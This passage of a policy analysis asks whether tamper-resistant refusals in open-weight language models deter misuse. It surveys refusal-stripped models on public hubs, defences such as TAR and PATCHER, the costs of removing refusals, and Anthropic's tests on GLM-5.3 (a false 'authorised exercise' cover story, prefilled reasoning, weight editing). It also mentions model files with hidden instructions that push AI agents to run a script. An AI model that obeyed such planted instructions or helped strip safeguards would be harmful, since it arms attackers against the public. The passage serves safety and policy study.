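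In the original example, blocking 90% of low-skill attempts reduces the expected successes from 2 to 1.1. If the developer responds by releasing a model that makes every remaining attempt more likely to succeed, an increase of about 82% in the success rate brings the total back to 2. If skilled attacks do 100 times as much damage as low-skill ones, an increase of less than 1% cancels the benefit. The objection is therefore strongest when most of the danger comes from people the refusal cannot stop.

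Companies sometimes misjudge their barriers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's filters did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, many with weak screening, were responsible for vetting them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on these filters when it judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low. The case concerns filters rather than refusals, and the number of people with access does not show that anyone misused it. Anthropic could apply the filters once it found the gap, but a developer that has published weights cannot repair the copies other people hold.

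Assuming that novices are harmless can also lead to false confidence. Brent and McKelvey warn that flawed safety assessments may create a "false sense of security" when they rely on attackers' lack of tacit knowledge. People who reject durable refusals because they think novices would fail anyway make a similar assumption, and could be wrong in the same way.

The usual reply to the objection is that a durable refusal is one of several layers of protection. Özcan and colleagues would combine safeguards in the model with measures such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly presents the company's precautions as "defense in depth", from containing models during research to protecting against misuse after release. Two layers that each stopped 90% of attempts would together stop 99% if their failures were independent. But failures are often related,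 since someone who can defeat one safeguard in a model may well be able to defeat another. Checks on physical materials make a more useful second layer because an attacker cannot get past them by changing the weights.

A developer can limit the danger of trusting a refusal too much by deciding whether to release the model as if the refusal had already failed. OpenAI came close to this with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, which assessed a maliciously fine-tuned version before release. Özcan and colleagues call the approach sensible but criticise the lack of outside oversight, and note that OpenAI compared the risk with that of other available models, a standard that shifts as those models improve. Adding a durable refusal gives skilled attackers nothing new if the developer would have published the model anyway. But if the developer publishes only because it trusts the refusal, anyone able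 to remove it gains a model they would not otherwise have had.

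## The view that one successful removal serves everyone

On a third view, an attacker's own skill is a poor guide to whether a refusal will stop them, because anyone who removes a model's refusals can also publish the result. Both of the views above sort people mainly by their own skill and means. On this view, a refusal can stop even a novice only if it withstands the most skilled person who is willing to share the modified model.

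### The ablest person willing to share

The person who removes a model's refusals and shares the result or the method may not want to harm anyone. A criminal group that defeats a durable refusal has a reason to keep the result to itself or charge for it, and a state programme has a reason to keep it secret. A hobbyist may give it away for recognition or on principle, and a researcher may publish the method to prove that the safeguard is weak. Hobbyists and researchers are not among the three kinds of malicious actor, but they largely determine what a low-skill opportunist can get.

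Suppose that n people try to remove a model's refusals and would share a success, and that each has an independent chance q of succeeding. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) identified at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts that had published models with their refusals removed. If all of them tried to remove a new model's refusals and each had a 1% chance of success, a stripped copy would almost certainly appear. If the safeguard stopped 999 of every 1,000 attackers, leaving each a 0.1% chance, the probability of a stripped copy would still be about 65%. At 0.01% each, it would be 10%.

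In practice these chances are not independent, because most people use the same few methods. A safeguard that resisted those methods could defeat nearly everyone, so the calculation may be too pessimistic. But it could also fail against everyone at once if somebody published a better method. Something like this happened with ordinary refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered in 2024 that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals still required a working knowledge of how models are built until late 2025, when a free tool automated the process. In November 2025 people used that tool to make more than half of the new models on Hugging Face that had their refusals removed.

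A developer can do little once this has happened. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix to published weights works only if users choose to adopt it, and someone who wants a compliant model has no reason to.

### Stripped copies on public hubs

Stokel-Walker reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Tags are a rough guide, since uploaders choose them and some stripped copies have none.

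Researchers have also made more systematic counts. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" in models' names, tags and descriptions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from a small set of known examples and trained a program to find others from their descriptions and from the models and data used to make them. 10a Labs combined keyword searches with a language model that sorted the results.

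| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages with terms suggesting weakened or missing safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |

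The totals differ mainly because the studies counted different things. About three quarters of the models Lin and colleagues found were compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The number of distinct stripped models is therefore probably in the low thousands. This estimate is uncertain because 10a Labs did not check its sorting against human judgement, and Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had removed a model's refusals.

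Tests on samples suggest that most of the models comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models complied with 80% of such requests on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified ones. Lin and colleagues found compliance rates of 69% for 84 models without safeguards and 23% for 22 models with them.

Download figures are harder to interpret. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular small model with its safeguards intact. One person can download the same model to several machines, and the hub gave no figures for about a tenth of the pages. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but the ten most popular models received nearly half of the downloads. Several of those ten are early or unfinished models whose developers never trained them to refuse.

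These counts are good evidence that many people will share a model stripped of its refusals, but much weaker evidence that those people could remove durable refusals, because the popular models they altered had ordinary refusals.

### Takedowns and mirrors

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that had been stripped of its refusals and marketed by its uploader for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another stripped version on the site, behind a page of conditions, with a claim that it refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a general model that no longer refuses anything is not clearly designed for any of these. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed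 one such model and left others.

Even a consistent policy would have to deal with copies. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original stripped model 2.4 times on average, often under different accounts. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. 10a Labs says copies of that account's models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting platforms. They found 1,670 on ModelScope, a Chinese platform where, according to Sokhansanj, the government regulates access to such models.

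A recent malware case shows that enforcement can be uneven even when nobody defends the files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that researchers found five malicious model pages on Hugging Face, at least four of which advertised uncensored models. Some of the files contained a Windows trojan, and others had hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five pages, but one of the files was still available from another registry.

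Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker it was "not altogether helpful" that Hugging Face made the resulting models so widely available. Takedowns may be the main obstacle for opportunists who can't remove safeguards themselves, though they do little against groups that can.

### Why people publish stripped copies

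People who strip refusals from models, or write tools to do it, usually deny that they are helping criminals. The developer of the automated tool told Stokel-Walker that removal just "turns a model into an answering machine". In an NPR interview, the developer compared AI to a search engine and objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. The developer also feared that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power, and was working to keep the tool available if hubs took down stripped models.

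A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, also includes the developer's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. The available data do not support this, nor do they suggest that most makers are criminals. Lin and colleagues sorted models by the uses their makers declared. About 44% offered general uncensored content and 30% sexual or similar role-play, while fewer than 4% were for offensive hacking. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications built on stripped models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

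Defenders have a better case. When an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to use commercial models to help analyse its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company used an open-weight model instead. Nothing indicates that this model was a stripped copy, but the episode explains why security staff want models that refuse less. Woodward also accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate software flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks.

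These motives matter because they determine how many skilled people will attack a safeguard. Durable refusals that blocked erotic fiction and security work would give thousands of hobbyists and professionals a reason to break them. Refusals limited to a few subjects, such as weapons capable of mass casualties, would annoy far fewer of these people. Arditi has called for research into a similar compromise that would let users customise models without removing all the safeguards. Nobody seems to have tested whether narrower refusals would attract fewer removal attempts, but narrowing them is an easy way to weaken the argument that one removal serves everyone.

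### What durability could still change

Even if someone eventually publishes a stripped copy, durable refusals could reduce the number of people able to make one. The best evidence is what happened after the automated tool made removal easier. The number of accounts that had published stripped models grew from about 640 to 1,055, according to 10a Labs, and monthly output rose from about 89 original models to 338, although the range of models available to strip was also growing. Harder removal would presumably reduce the supply, but perhaps not from the makers who matter most, because it would probably discourage the occasional ones first. Some 61% of the accounts had published only one stripped model, while 22 accounts had made 31% of the total. One prolific account's 192 models gave rise to about 1,800 copies by other people.

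Sokhansanj noticed a possible sign of resistance in Microsoft's Phi models. Their share of stripped models fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. He suggests that their specialised training may have made the safeguards harder to remove. Fewer people may also have wanted to use Phi, and the study did not test the two explanations against each other.

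Durable refusals could also lengthen the wait for a stripped copy. There seems to be no systematic study of such waits, but GLM-5.3 gives a rough idea of how short they are now. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described the new model on 14 August. By 8 September, less than four weeks later, a start-up was selling access to a version it had stripped itself, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The removal may have taken very little of that time.

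How much a longer wait would help depends on whether other developers also use durable refusals. If refusals in every leading open-weight model took six months to break, people who rely on stripped copies would always be about six months behind the best open-weight model. If only one developer used such refusals, these people could get a stripped copy of a rival's model much sooner. Any specific figure for the delay is a guess without estimates of how long durable refusals would withstand public attempts to remove them.

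Removing a durable refusal might also damage the model. With ordinary refusals the damage appears to be small. In Sokhansanj's tests, 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. This is a limited measure of quality, since a coherent answer can still be wrong. Stripped copies vary in how readily they comply, but Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after its refusals were removed. The shared-removal argument depends on the quality of the best copy in circulation, because most users can ignore the bad ones. Novices may find it harder to tell good copies from bad, especially if some are malware.

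Takedowns might be more effective if durable refusals made stripped copies scarce, though this is a guess. A hub could perhaps remove five originals before they spread, but it has little hope of removing thousands in time. Distribution is already concentrated. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and 20 accounts served 86% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data. But copying a file takes no skill, so the hub would have to act quickly. When Lin and colleagues studied Hugging Face, it relied on user reports and had flagged only 16.5% of the models they identified.

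There is better evidence that easy access affects use. 10a Labs found that new applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the automated tool appeared and coincided with the growth of a registry that made models easy to install. About 43% of the applications mentioned that registry, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. This is a correlation among software developers rather than a trial with novices, but it suggests that removing stripped models from the most convenient places could reduce their use, even if determined people could still find them.

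### The cost of running a large copy

A stripped copy is of little use to someone who cannot run it. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion weights, or roughly 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. The leading open-weight models are much larger. Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) gives the size of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, as 753 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that is about 1.5 terabytes. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce this to about 380 gigabytes, still more than fifteen 24-gigabyte graphics cards could hold. A home computer can also use its ordinary memory, but the model then runs more slowly.

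Hardware is therefore an obstacle for low-skill opportunists, but a company with the hardware can remove that obstacle for all its customers, much as one person can remove a refusal for everyone. The start-up with the stripped GLM-5.3 runs the model for its customers and does not offer the weights for download. A subscription costs $20 a month (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). Another company that 10a Labs examined charged 20 cents per million input tokens for a smaller uncensored model. Such services used to be rare. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a major service that resells access to models.

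A copy of a model with its refusals removed takes about as much computing to run as the original, so the cost of using the original is a reasonable guide to what a hosted copy might cost. Goniomma reports that GLM-5.2 cost $2.40 per task on a test of office work. At that price, a hundred substantial tasks would cost $240, which many opportunists could afford and a criminal group could afford easily.

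A durable refusal would hinder these companies too, since they have to remove it before selling access, but one successful removal would serve all their customers. But those customers would give up the privacy of running a model at home.

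## What removal costs and who can pay it

A durable refusal does little good unless it makes the first successful removal much harder. Researchers usually measure this difficulty by counting the fine-tuning steps needed before the model starts to comply. But a safeguard can withstand many steps and still take attackers little money, time or skill to remove.

### TAR's results

Tamirisa and colleagues applied their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, training it against simulated attacks of only 64 steps each. The attacks in their main tests usually ran for 1,000 steps and sometimes for 5,000, so TAR could succeed only if resistance to short attacks carried over to much longer ones.

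TAR often made hazardous knowledge harder to restore. In one test, an attacker tried to restore a TAR model's knowledge of biosecurity. The attacker's training error stopped falling after about 200 steps and was still high after 1,000. With an older method, the error fell in fewer than 20 steps to a level at which the knowledge usually returns.

This success depended on what the training rewarded. When it rewarded a large error, the model learned to raise its error sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead hindered the rehearsed attack throughout.

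TAR did much less for refusals:

| Test | Undefended model | TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions answered correctly after attacks | 70.5% | 31.3% |
| Chemical security questions answered correctly after attacks | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| Cybersecurity questions answered correctly after attacks | 46.4% | 29.5% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded after attacks | 72.5% | 63.9% |

Guessing would give 25% on the first three tests, so TAR kept the model's scores close to chance. The last test, which measured refusals, used five fine-tuning attacks rather than 28, and nearly two thirds of jailbreaks still succeeded. The undefended model in that row already had ordinary refusal training, so TAR improved on that by less than nine percentage points.

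TAR also made the models less useful. The biosecurity version's score on general knowledge fell from 67.3% to 54.9%, and the refusal version's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. The knowledge safeguards also failed against two of the 28 attacks, both using lightweight fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues expected later work to fix this easily, but lightweight fine-tuning is the kind that people with little computing power are most likely to use.

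### What outside testers found

Other researchers soon questioned such results. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that Qi and colleagues critically examined how well TAR and another defence, RepNoise, worked, and published their code. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says Qi and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had thoroughly tested several such defences against fine-tuning of all a model's weights.

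Safeguards have resisted far less fine-tuning in outside tests than their developers claimed. *TamperBench* cites a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguard, the most resistant lasted several hundred steps. Outside researchers can look for attacks that the developers didn't anticipate.

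*TamperBench* was an attempt to test all the defences in the same way. It covered 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, a program ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. A separate grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

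Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, and each had a worst score above 0.74. The most damaging attack combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak. It scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when applied to the whole model and 0.81 in its lightweight form. These differences are small, so an attacker would lose little by choosing the cheapest method.

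The limit on lost ability changed some results. Without it, the program found a version of one Qwen model that looked very harmful but scored only 18% on the general test, down from 59%.

Among the defended models, TAR did best, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But it scored only about 18% on the general test before anyone attacked it, compared with 45% for the undefended version. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Few people would use a model that much weaker, so a developer would have little reason to release it.

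*TamperBench* also applied seven defences to three models of about 8 billion weights. Four barely changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks on the two models that already had safety training. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general abilities, and the attacked models still scored at least 0.70.

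Defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. After the team tuned one defence for this attack, the harmfulness score on a Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a weak attack is more like an honest developer accidentally choosing bad data than a determined attempt to remove refusals. Current methods may therefore be worth using to prevent accidents, even though the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 under the strong attack for every defence the team tuned this way.

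Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. In a smaller set of tests, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after lightweight fine-tuning, while the 8-billion version reached 0.83. Size alone does not seem to make refusals harder to remove, but nobody appears to have measured how a defence's durability changes with model size.

### Longer rehearsals

One newer defence, PATCHER, tries to correct a weakness in TAR. Rehearsing a long attack takes a lot of computing, and TAR has to rehearse new ones for every adjustment to the model. PATCHER rehearses one long attack, records how far it moved each weight, and reuses that record for many adjustments. If δ is the recorded movement and θ the current weights, the training minimises

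α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L is large when the model fails to give safe answers, and α sets the weight of the attacked model relative to the intact one. The first term keeps the model safe after the rehearsed attack, and the second keeps it safe without an attack.

The team also worked out mathematically why longer rehearsals should help. At each adjustment the training program has to estimate which change to the weights would best preserve safety after a real attack. In simplified notation, the relative error σ of this estimate satisfies

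σ ≤ η · [ A · T_real + B · (T_real − T_rehearsed) ] + smaller terms

T_real and T_rehearsed are the numbers of steps in the real and rehearsed attacks, η is the size of each step, and A and B depend on the model and the data. Rehearsing an attack as long as the real one removes the second term. The first term still grows with the length of the real attack, so the guarantee weakens against an attacker who trains for longer, however long the rehearsal.

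The main tests used a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion weights. The team fine-tuned it on three different harmful datasets and measured how often the result complied with three sets of harmful requests. The table averages over the three sets:

| Attacker's training data | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 51% | 88% | 21% |
| Second dataset | 56% | 85% | 35% |
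| Third dataset | 57% | 89% | 48% |

PATCHER clearly beat its rivals on the first dataset, the source of the team's headline figures. Its advantage was much smaller on the third, where one set of requests succeeded 71% of the time against PATCHER and 76% against ordinary safety training. An attacker can try several datasets and keep the best result, so the third result is a better guide to PATCHER's protection than the first. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training throughout. This may partly reflect how the PATCHER team set it up, but it is another sign that a defence's results can change greatly when someone else tests it.

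The team reports that PATCHER also works on larger models and against some jailbreaks. Outside testers may well find weaknesses in it, as they did with earlier defences. A defence that withstands fine-tuning may also not protect against other changes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that methods other than fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on a TAR model, in some cases to several times what it had been.

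### Turning steps into dollars

A rule of thumb for the computing used in training makes it possible to estimate what a given number of steps costs. Training takes about six arithmetical operations per weight for each token, so

operations ≈ 6 × N × B × S

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, B is the number of tokens processed in each step, and S is the number of steps.

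Suppose each step processes 32,000 tokens, and a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. For a model with 8 billion weights, 1,000 steps would take about an hour and cost about $2. Even the 5,000-step attacks in TAR's tests would cost about $11, or $110 if the attacker used the chips only a tenth as efficiently. For a model with 100 times as many weights, 5,000 steps would cost about $1,100, assuming its safeguard took no more steps to remove.

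A defence that withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps would therefore add little to an attacker's computing bill unless the model was very large. It would have to block attacks entirely, or make them so unreliable that the attacker needed many runs to find one that worked.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on hazardous documents. By the same arithmetic, that much training would cost less than $20 under these ideal conditions, or about $200 by a more cautious estimate. Both figures exclude the cost of the documents. They apply to trying to restore filtered knowledge in a small model, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of removing a refusal.

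### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

The best evidence on the cost of removal for a leading model comes from Anthropic, which examined GLM-5.3 in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking abilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

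*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives detailed results from a comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders. On a test that required a complete attack using a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test.

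These success rates are low, but an attacker can make many attempts and needs only one to work. One Anthropic researcher ran GLM-5.3 for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The eight-hour run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

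The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.3 separately and called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far, but found it about four months behind the best American models. On the browser test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American score was 100%. CAISI awarded partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, so its percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's. The two studies are still broadly consistent, because a model that nearly matches the five-month-old Mythos Preview would be a few months behind the leaders.

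According to Axios, Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and the finished model did refuse direct requests to attack critical systems. Anthropic tried three ways round those refusals, each 50 times in a simulated setting:

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Same method against Claude |
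|---|---|---|
| A cover story about an authorised security exercise | 64% | Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | Anthropic's service does not allow it |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals | 100% | Outsiders do not have the weights |

The 64% comes from only 50 attempts, so it could easily be off by a dozen percentage points. That is still a high rate for a method that needs no computing budget or machine-learning skill, and a durable refusal might not prevent it.

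Editing GLM-5.3's weights took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The edited model refused between 2% and 12%, and its score on science questions did not fall. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200, which is almost three quarters less.

These figures are for removing ordinary refusals by direct editing. They don't show how long GLM-5.3's safeguards would last under fine-tuning, and they exclude wages and the cost of running the finished model.

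Anthropic benefits commercially if open-weight models look dangerous and their refusals look easy to remove. As Vonk points out, it does not publish its own weights, it competes with cheap models such as GLM-5.3, and it ended its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. CAISI's assessment supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable, but not the claim that it is almost equal to Mythos Preview. The claim that removal is easy also has some outside support, because altered versions appeared online within days of the model's release. The $4,400 figure comes only from Anthropic, and removing refusals from a very different model could cost much more or less.

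### How high the price could go

Suppose that a future defence made removal from a model like GLM-5.3 a hundred times as expensive, raising the cost from $4,400 to $440,000. None of the defences described here has shown anything like this effect. Even if one did, the price would probably fall over time:

| Years after release | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
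| 0 | $440,000 | $440,000 |
| 1 | $314,000 | $105,000 |
| 2 | $224,000 | $25,000 |
| 3 | $160,000 | $5,900 |

The slower rate assumes that only computing gets cheaper. The faster rate also assumes that methods improve threefold each year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed to train a model to a given standard by roughly the same factor each year. Both rates assume that past trends continue smoothly and that computing makes up nearly all of the cost.

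The faster rate may be too pessimistic for removal itself, because the published model stays the same size and better ways of training new models do not necessarily make an old model's refusals easier to remove. Attack methods could improve more slowly than training methods, but one discovery might also suddenly reduce the cost from $440,000 to a few thousand dollars.

The faster rate better fits the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, which is the most anyone would pay for removal. If training costs fell 4.2-fold a year, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $100,000 after 3.2 years and about $10,000 after 4.8 years.

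Even a very successful defence may therefore work only until training an equivalent model becomes cheaper than removing the refusal. If removal costs $440,000 at first and gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, while training an equivalent model costs $10 million at first and gets 4.2 times cheaper each year, the two costs meet after about 2.8 years at roughly $170,000. After that, an attacker would do better to train a new model, and making the refusal harder to remove would achieve nothing. For a model that initially costs $100 million to train, the two costs would meet after almost five years.

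In practice, the most an attacker would pay to remove a model's refusals may be lower. Someone planning one kind of attack does not need a model that can also do unrelated tasks, and a narrower model might cost much less to train. An attacker who can get another model that is good enough will not pay more for removal than that model costs, and a copy with the refusals already removed may be free.

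A developer who wants removal to still cost more than $10,000 after three years would need it to cost about $27,000 at release if the cost falls at the slower rate, or about $740,000 at the faster rate. Those figures are about six and 170 times Anthropic's $4,400. The first seems a plausible research goal, but the second would need a defence far better than any in these tests.

The value of a three-year delay depends on the danger. If help with hacking is delayed, defenders have time to use newer models to find and fix flaws, so an old model may become less dangerous. Instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date in the same way, so a delay helps only if governments and companies use it to improve measures such as vaccines, detection and checks on DNA orders.

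### Who could pay

RAND's budgets for single operations give a rough idea of who could afford removal at different prices. The next table uses $1,000 for an opportunist, $1 million for an organised criminal group and $10 million to $1 billion for a state programme. It assumes the actor does the work alone and can spend the whole budget on it.

| Cost of removal | Low-skill opportunist | Organised criminal group | State programme |
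|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1,200, ordinary refusals with experience | Slightly over budget | Yes | Yes |
| $4,400, ordinary refusals at the first attempt | No, unless they use savings or share the cost | Yes | Yes |
| $44,000, ten times as much | No | Yes, for about 4% of the budget | Yes |
| $440,000, a hundred times as much | No | Possibly, for almost half of the budget | Yes |
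| $4.4 million, a thousand times as much | No | No | Yes, though a large expense for all but the richest |
| $100 million, a possible training cost | No | No | Only for top-priority operations of the richest states |

A tenfold increase in price would change little in this table. The opportunist already could not comfortably afford $4,400, and a criminal group could easily afford $44,000 if it expected to make millions. A hundredfold increase could make removal a bad investment for many criminal groups. A defence would have to raise the price more than 200-fold to put removal out of reach for all of them.

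The $1,000 budget only defines a category, and some individuals would spend far more. Many people with ordinary jobs, including a trained biologist or an ideologically committed attacker, could find $4,400 for something they cared about. They are an important exception because a tenfold increase in cost might stop them, though it would hardly affect an organised group.

The figures are also for a very large model. Removing ordinary refusals from a model that runs on a home computer may cost only a few dollars, which anyone could pay. The main obstacle for small models is therefore knowing how to do it.

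### AI agents in place of machine-learning skill

AI agents are making that knowledge less important. The agents in *PostTrainBench* already trained small models without human help. An agent can also easily test whether it has removed an ordinary refusal, because it only has to check that the model complies and still answers other questions well.

Much of the remaining skill is trial and error, which a program can also do. The strong attacks in *TamperBench* came from an automatic search through dozens of settings. An agent could run a similar search for someone who did not understand the settings. The attacker would still need to describe the aim, pay for the computing and recognise a good result.

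An agent that already knew what an experienced team knows could also save a beginner money. Anthropic's estimates imply that experience saves about 1,600 hours of chip time, so the beginner's computing bill could fall from $4,400 towards $1,200. The saving in labour might be larger, since an engineer who charged $100 an hour and took two weeks would add about $8,000, nearly twice the computing cost of Anthropic's first attempt.

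Durable refusals should be harder for agents to remove, because a new defence may require someone to invent a new removal method. But once a human researcher published a working method, agents would become much more useful to attackers, because they could adapt it to other models. Removing the defence would then no longer require real expertise.

If commercial agents declined to help, the attacker could turn to an open-weight agent whose refusals someone had already removed.

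The opportunist gains the most skill from an AI agent but still has to pay for the computing. An organised criminal group could already hire an engineer, so an agent mainly saves it wages and reduces the number of people who know about the plan. If agents keep improving, a durable refusal that relies on attackers' ignorance will lose its effect sooner than one that takes a lot of computing to remove.

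## Whether opportunists and criminals have other routes

An attacker who can't remove a durable refusal may be able to use another model instead. Criminals can already rent compliant models or buy access to closed ones, and some of the strongest open-weight models will help with hacking tasks unmodified. Whether durable refusals would stop these attackers depends on how much worse the alternatives are for them.

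### Where attackers get AI help now

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of 24 November 2026, describes attacks in which AI agents do much of the work. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's closed model without its permission. The attack software, which security testers originally developed to probe defences, lets a model work through an intrusion step by step. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent example of this software.

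The NCSC's post is based on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors. Traces on a victim's network may identify the attack software, but they probably rarely show which model directed it or whether anyone had removed that model's refusals. So the post is good evidence that attackers use both open models and resold access, but it doesn't establish which they use more.

According to Martin, the NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. Attacks of this kind may not need the best model available, which would make it easier for attackers to switch to another model.

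Some criminals buy a finished service instead. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, an "uncensored" chatbot that a seller began advertising on a hacking forum in August 2026. According to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026), the forum advertisement listed prices of $35 to $75 a month, while the service's website listed $22 to about $47. The seller claims the model is proprietary and has 120 billion weights. Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service uses Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

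Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and it supplied the code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus complies but not that its help is useful. An advertisement also doesn't show how many people have paid for the service. If the service does run on Qwen, its operator could keep using the current Qwen model no matter how durable the refusals in later versions were.

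Other services depend on closed models. The security company ThreatDown found that one of them, Kriminal.ai, was reselling access to xAI's model Grok. Durable refusals in open-weight models would not affect such a business. xAI could close the accounts or improve its safeguards, though those safeguards may have many weaknesses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

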